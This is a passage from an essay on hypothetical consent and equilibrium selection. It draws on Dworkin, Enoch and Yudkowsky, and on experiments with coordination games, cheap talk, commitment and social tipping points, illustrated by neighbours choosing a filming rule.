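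When no option suits everybody, Arbital suggests something like flipping a coin, which seems fair between Ann and Ben. But what happens if people fail to agree can also affect what they agree to. In a note added to the account in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a scheme for combining volitions in which people negotiate knowing that a lottery will choose a dictator if there is no deal. Suppose 1 per cent of people would use that power to create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, while any other winner would create something worth 1. For someone in the majority, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. She would be better off accepting an agreement worth 0 to her, so the 1 per cent could demand almost everything in return for not creating hell.

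The remaining reply is to ask actual people. Their choice would have an authority that no simulation has, and asking them fits with leaving options open. But waiting for them to choose is not neutral. Ben's camera keeps recording while the neighbours wait, and once someone shares a recording, they can't take it back. A temporary ban would keep more options open, but it would give Ann the rule she wants in the meantime.

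People may also wait forever for others to join. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) argues that good strategies for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI may never get started if important actors hesitate because they fear that others won't join. Similarly, if nobody accepts the filming rule now and the theorist doesn't intervene, the neighbours may all keep refusing it even if all five would prefer that everyone accept.

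Asking actual people brings back the ignorance, bias and unequal power that the theorist wanted to remove by idealising them. Yudkowsky would address this gradually, by giving people's direct votes more weight as their decisions come closer to what they would want on reflection. This would not reduce the number of equilibria, but wiser people could still choose one together.

A theorist who can't wait that long could use idealisation to rule out bad rules and let actual people choose from the rest, where their mistakes would do less harm. This is close to Gaus's view, and it too could leave people with an unfair rule.

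### Whether evidence of reasons escapes Dworkin's objection

Even if an imagined agreement had only one possible outcome, it might not bind anybody. Ronald Dworkin wrote in *The Original Position*, his 1973 essay on Rawls, that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose we are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. You want to throw the hand in, but I refuse because I know I am going to win. You might say that I would have agreed to throw it in if someone had raised the possibility before we started. Dworkin thinks this only points out that throwing the hand in is fair and sensible. If I could answer that argument, the fact that I would have agreed would add nothing.

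Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, separates two worries about hypothetical consent. One is that consent is a power, and a power has its usual effect only if someone uses it. The other is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. Suppose the ban binds the neighbours because they would agree to it, and they would agree to it because it protects their privacy and burdens them little. Then these facts about the ban explain why it binds them, and we can leave out the agreement.

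However, an agreement that does not make a rule binding can still be evidence that there are good reasons for the rule. David Enoch compares this with asking "What would Jesus do?" A person can treat the answer as a sign of what is right without thinking that it makes anything right. Rawls used his contract similarly. In a passage Dworkin quotes, Rawls says we should take an interest in the agreement because we do in fact accept the conditions under which the parties make it. Dworkin's objection does not defeat this use of a contract, and Dworkin also thinks the original position must draw attention to an independent argument.

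But the evidence may not extend to the choice between equilibria. If the idealised neighbours restrict filming in every outcome, they probably have good reasons for restricting it. When they settle on the ban in one simulation, each may accept it because the others do, and this gives the real neighbours no reason to prefer it. Dworkin discusses a similar case. Suppose I would have agreed to your poker rule only because you insisted on it and I badly wanted to play. My hypothetical agreement is then no argument for applying the rule to me now.

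How much a simulation tells Ann depends on what determines its result. Suppose she initially thinks the ban and the exception are equally likely to be the better rule, and idealised groups settle on the better one 80 per cent of the time. If a simulated group settles on the ban, she should become 80 per cent confident that the ban is better. But if the result depends only on who speaks first, groups settle on the ban equally often whether or not it is better, so she should remain at 50 per cent.

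Hypothetical consent may sometimes matter as more than evidence. Dworkin accepts that a doctor may ask whether an unconscious patient would consent to a blood transfusion. Enoch argues that in some cases it matters whether a decision fits a person's deep commitments, because she would otherwise be alienated from what happens to her. He thinks hypothetical consent can meet this concern but cannot respect her sovereignty, her authority to make the decision herself. Ben's commitments might allow him to live under either the ban or the exception without feeling alienated. If so, they do not determine which rule he would choose, and a theorist who makes the choice for him in imagination does not respect his authority to make it himself.

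## What experiments show about how groups settle on an equilibrium

If a theorist leaves the choice between acceptable rules to actual people, something must still lead them to one rule rather than another. Gaus expects this to be history and accident. Harsanyi's later theory selects the less risky equilibrium, and on the view that draws on Gilbert's work, people settle on a rule by committing themselves to it. Experimenters can compare these explanations by giving similar groups the same equilibria and changing one thing at a time, such as the size of the group or whether its members can talk.

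Participants in these experiments are often students and usually play for small sums. They choose numbers, colours or names, which is much closer to complying with a rule than to accepting it. So the experiments can show what leads real groups to settle on one equilibrium, but not whether that equilibrium is justified or whether idealised people would choose it.

### Whether people's choices are conditional

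We assumed the five neighbours' thresholds. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured something similar. They put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor. The group gained from every contribution, but each student would earn most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did.

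Each student first chose a single contribution. She then filled in a table with 21 entries, stating how much she would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. In each group of four, a die roll picked one student whose contribution was taken from her table, while the other three contributed the single amounts they had chosen. Any entry could therefore affect a student's earnings. The students played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

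| How the student's contribution changed as the others gave more | Students |
|---|---|
| It rose | 22 |
| It stayed at zero | 13 |
| It rose until the others gave about half their tokens, then fell | 6 |
| Some other pattern | 3 |

Half the students were therefore conditional cooperators, but only four of them matched the others' average exactly, and most gave somewhat less. In 2018, Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 replications and found the same broad pattern, with about 60 per cent conditional cooperators and about a fifth free riders.

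Together, the tables work like an acceptance map, with contributions in place of acceptance. If four people always match the others' average, every common contribution from 0 to 20 is a fixed point. If a free rider replaces one of them, the only fixed point is zero. Suppose the three remaining matchers start by giving 12. Each sees the others give 12, 12 and 0, an average of 8, so they cut their contributions to 8, then to about 5, and so on towards zero. Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively explain the usual decline of contributions in repeated experiments this way. Someone who saw only the final contributions might conclude that nobody had been willing to contribute.

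The students responded to what others did, but people may also respond to what they believe others think, and those beliefs may be wrong. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied such a case in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). They brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh in groups of about 30 and asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 per cent said yes, but roughly three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed.

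The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-search service. Of the men who had been told the figure, 32 per cent signed their wives up, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives.

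Some of these men were holding back because they misjudged one another, and learning the truth about the others was enough to get them to sign up. But most of the men who were told the truth still didn't sign up, so mistaken beliefs explain only part of their reluctance.

### Groups left to themselves

Fischbacher's game has only one equilibrium when players care only about money, and in it nobody contributes. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) studies how groups choose between equilibria, using a game that has seven. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7. She receives 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort anyone chooses, minus 10 cents times her own effort. If everyone chooses 7, each gets $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each gets 70 cents. Someone who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 gets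 only 10 cents.

Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7. Any effort is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone does best if they all choose 7. Yet groups of 14 to 16 people, who could not talk and learned only the lowest effort after each round, ended up near the worst equilibrium, in which everyone chooses 1. In the first round, 31 per cent chose 7 and 2 per cent chose 1, but by the tenth, 72 per cent chose 1. When some of these people later played in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7.

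Pairs and large groups faced the same payoffs, but raising one's effort was riskier in a large group. Each step up costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents if everyone else's effort is at least as high, so it is worth taking only if the chance of that is above one half. A player with one partner must therefore be more than 50 per cent sure of that person, while a player with 15 others who choose independently must be more than 95 per cent sure of each. A player in a pair can also accept a low payoff for a round or two to show her partner that she will keep choosing 7. In a large group, one person's extra effort does not raise the minimum.

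Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, repeated the game with groups of nine over eight rounds. They note that the contrast between pairs and larger groups seems to depend largely on how the experimenter matches the players, so size may not be the whole explanation. In their four sessions without communication, about 80 per cent of players chose 7 in the first round. If each of a player's eight groupmates independently has an 80 per cent chance of choosing 7, all eight do so only about 17 per cent of the time. In three of the sessions, one person chose 1, and efforts soon fell. Average earnings ranged from $4.23 to $4.90, whereas each player would have earned $5.60 if everyone had chosen 1 in every round.

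Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt kept the group size at two and varied only the cost of effort. According to *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023), each player chose an effort from 110 to 170 and received the lower of the two efforts minus a cost for each unit of their own. Players coordinated well on 170 when a unit cost 0.1, but chose 110 about half the time when it cost 0.9. At either cost, any matching pair of efforts is an equilibrium, and both players earn the most when both choose 170. However, adding a unit of effort raises a player's payoff on average only if the probability that the other player's effort is at least that high exceeds the unit's cost. A player must therefore be more than 10 per cent sure of this when a unit costs 0.1, and more than 90 per cent sure when it costs 0.9.

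Myung and Romero (2013), in *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, likewise found that as the cost of effort rose, effort fell and groups settled on an equilibrium faster. These results count against the idea that ordinary people will find the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They fit an explanation based on risk much better, although people do not follow any exact criterion of risk dominance.

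History seems to matter more when one person cannot spoil the result for everybody. In the median game, players again choose numbers from 1 to 7, but their payoffs depend on the group's median choice. *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991) tested payoff dominance, safety and precedent in such games. The first round's median persisted every time, even when a better equilibrium was available.

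Precedent may explain which equilibrium a group settles on, but the economist Omar Al-Ubaydli gives another possible explanation. A group of cautious people might start low and stay low because they are cautious, and they would make the same choice even if they forgot the previous round. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to change a group's history without changing its members.

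In Van Huyck's 1990 experiment, after the large groups had fallen to 1, the researchers made effort free for several rounds, and nearly everyone chose 7. When the researchers restored the cost, the groups soon fell back to 1 despite their recent success. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, argues that the traditional refinements of equilibrium do not account for such patterns. He explains them by people adapting to what they have seen while still unsure about one another.

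Groups can sometimes reach a better equilibrium without talk or a promise. Blume and Ortmann describe two experiments in which people paid to take part in the median game, at a price set by an auction in one and by the experimenters in the other. In both, the players reached the best equilibrium. Suppose each player has paid $1.05. The four lowest equilibria pay $1.00 or less, so anyone who settled for one of them would lose money. If all the players can see that the others have paid too, they can expect one another to aim higher, which narrows the set of plausible equilibria.

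### What messages add

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send and bind nobody. In practice, these messages often help groups coordinate a great deal, although in theory they might change nothing, since everyone can ignore them and all the original equilibria remain.

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues compared one-way messages, sent by one player, with two-way messages, sent by both. In a two-player game with a safe option and a risky but better one, like the stag hunt, two-way messages always led to the better equilibrium, but one-way messages did not always do so. One explanation is that someone who sends a message and gets no answer can't be sure the other person believes it. In a different game that also included a cooperative strategy, one-way messages helped, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination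 failures.

Blume and Ortmann tested the effect of messages in their groups of nine. Before each round, every player sent a number from 1 to 7, and the screen showed how many players had sent each number. The table shows the number of sessions in which at least five of the nine players ended up choosing 7.

| Game | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Minimum | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

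With so few sessions, the difference in the minimum game is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, though earlier groups without messages had failed in the same way. A majority is also a lenient standard for this game, because one low choice hurts everyone. But average earnings show a similar pattern. They were above $5.60 in six of the eight sessions with messages, and in one session all nine players earned the maximum of $10.40.

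In the median game, messages raised the share of players who chose 7 in the first round from 29 to 54 per cent. In the minimum game, about 80 per cent chose 7 in the first round with or without messages. Messages helped in later rounds, perhaps because players could announce 7 again after a disappointing round and see that others were still willing to choose it. Half the players changed their message at least once, and Blume and Ortmann suggest that the messages worked partly as a kind of negotiation.

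Robert Aumann's worry that talk may not reveal what players intend applies to the minimum game, since even someone who means to choose 4 would like the others to think she will choose 7. Yet 86 per cent of the players who announced 7 in the first round did choose it. The worry was more justified in the two sessions that failed, where many players announced 7 but chose a lower number, while others announced 1 and chose it. One of these groups ended at the worst equilibrium and the other settled around 4 and 5.

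Free conversation can have an even larger effect, provided people have a clear reason to do what they agree on. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), groups of four played ten repeated games without talking and ten with a chat beforehand, choosing in each round whether to cooperate. When there was a three-in-four chance of a further round, chat raised cooperation from nearly zero to almost complete. When the chance was one in two, cooperation was only just an equilibrium, and people struggled to coordinate even after talking.

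In most of these games, everyone prefers the same equilibrium, so the players are like neighbours who all want a filming rule but fear that the others won't accept it. Such games don't test what happens when some neighbours prefer a total ban and others prefer the doorbell exception. The four economists who ran the 1992 experiment had studied that kind of conflict in 1989. Without messages, pairs matched about half the time. When one player could announce a choice, pairs matched about 95 per cent of the time, usually on the announcer's favourite. When both could, pairs matched only about 55 per cent of the time, since each player tended to announce their own favourite.

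When people agree about which equilibrium is best, they need to reassure one another, which is easier if everyone can speak. If they disagree, letting only one person speak ends the deadlock, but that person gets the rule they want. This supports the worry that whoever proposes a rule first has a lot of power.

### What binding choices add

Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, come closest to separating the effect of commitment from that of non-binding messages. In a minimum-effort game, they let people communicate while gradually committing themselves to what they said, and compared this with several kinds of non-binding communication. Gradual commitment raised payoffs significantly and led to more efficient results than non-binding communication alone.

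For example, suppose Ann and Ben play their stag hunt, in which each gets 4 if both accept, 3 for refusing and 0 for accepting alone. Each posts a choice that everyone can see. From time to time, one of them gets a chance to change their choice, and the choices posted when time runs out are final.

1. Both start by refusing.
2. If Ann changes to accepting and Ben later gets a chance to respond, he will accept too, because joining her pays 4 and refusing pays 3.
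3. Let *q* be the probability that Ben gets that chance. If Ann can't change back, accepting brings her 4*q* on average, and she gets 3 if both keep refusing.
4. She should therefore go first if *q* is above 75 per cent. With plenty of time left, it will be close to 100 per cent.

In the ordinary stag hunt, Ann also has to be 75 per cent sure that Ben will accept, but whether he does depends on what he expects her to do. Here it depends mainly on how much time is left. If she had only sent a message, Ben still couldn't be sure she meant it. Theory predicts that the procedure Avoyan and Ramos used leaves only the best equilibrium.

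Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia (2016) reach a similar theoretical result for a competition to play a minimum-effort game. Each person proposes an effort, and the highest proposers get to play. If players are bound by their proposals, the only equilibrium is fully efficient. If they can revise their efforts afterwards, there is also an equilibrium in which the proposals mean nothing.

Part of the benefit may come from players being able to watch one another. In *The effect of continuous-time cheap talk in the experimental minimum effort game*, players who could keep changing a non-binding message and constantly see everyone else's chose higher efforts than players who could send only one message. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, Deck and Nikiforakis (2012) let people see one another's actual choices in real time. Almost all groups reached the best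 equilibrium when everyone could see everyone else's choices, but groups arranged in a circle, where people could see only their immediate neighbours' choices, did no better than groups that could not see any choices.

This result applies to the five neighbours. If each knows only what the people next door have decided, they may all be too unsure about the rest of the building to accept. A notice in the lobby with everyone's name on it could help more than private conversations, even before anyone makes a binding commitment.

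Avoyan and Ramos's result still shows that binding people gradually can achieve more than talk alone. But the commitments in their experiment differ from Gilbert's joint commitments, because each player commits only her own choice, and the rules of the game hold her to it. The experiment does not test whether members' standing to rebuke one another helps a group settle on an equilibrium.

An oath may be a little closer to what Gilbert has in mind, because it can influence people without changing the payoffs. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before they exchanged messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50 per cent, the messages became more truthful, and players trusted them more. But each player swore separately, and only to be honest, so the oath didn't commit them to any particular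 equilibrium.

### Whether a committed minority can move a group

A few people who refuse to go along with a group's settled choice may be able to change it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people. Members met in changing pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, earning money if they matched and losing it if they didn't. After each group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began using a different one and stuck to it.

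The researchers assigned people to groups at random and varied the share of confederates. The old name survived when confederates made up less than about a quarter of the group, but when they made up a quarter or more, most of the other members adopted the new name. This threshold is well below the 51 per cent that classical stability analysis suggests, according to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*.

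A minority can succeed because people respond to their recent encounters, which vary. Suppose each person in a large group uses whichever of two names came up at least twice in her last three encounters. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name and everyone else starts with the old one, about 16 per cent of the others will hear the new name at least twice and switch. The new name then comes up more often, and eventually everyone switches. If only 10 per cent always use the new name, switching stops when about 7 per cent of the others have switched.

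The tipping point in this example is about 11 per cent. It rises to about 17 per cent if people base their choice on their last five encounters, and approaches half as they consider more encounters. So a tipping point of a quarter isn't a general law of social change. Centola's groups also had little reason to prefer either name, and people who care about a rule may be much harder to sway.

The confederates had another advantage that real reformers lack, since they lost nothing they cared about when they failed to match. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied groups whose reformers had to come from among their own members. The members' preferences gradually moved away from the established choice, but anyone who abandoned it too early was penalized for not conforming.

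Suppose people meet in random pairs and choose blue or green. Failing to match lowers a person's payoff by 4, and everyone now values green at 1 more than blue. If *p* is the share of others who choose green, green brings 1 − 4(1 − *p*) and blue brings −4*p*, so a person should switch to green only if *p* is above 37.5 per cent. If green were worth 2 more than blue, the threshold would be 25 per cent. But nobody has reason to switch first unless green is worth over 4 more than blue, even though everyone would gain by switching together if they preferred green at all.

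In 96 per cent of cases, a threshold model of this general kind correctly predicted whether the groups would abandon the harmful norm. Many groups kept the norm. This happened even when the members chose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. The people who started a change tended to dislike conformity more and to be more willing to take risks.

Centola's experiment shows what a committed minority can do once it exists, but such a minority may never form, for reasons the later experiment shows. That later finding makes actual convergence weaker evidence of what people currently want. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* notes that it is hard to know whether a norm reflects people's attitudes at a given time or has outlasted them.

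In the same experiment, measures that helped people reach a common understanding of the benefits of change led most groups to abandon the harmful norm. This gives some practical support to Scanlon's suggestion that people who need a rule should say so publicly.
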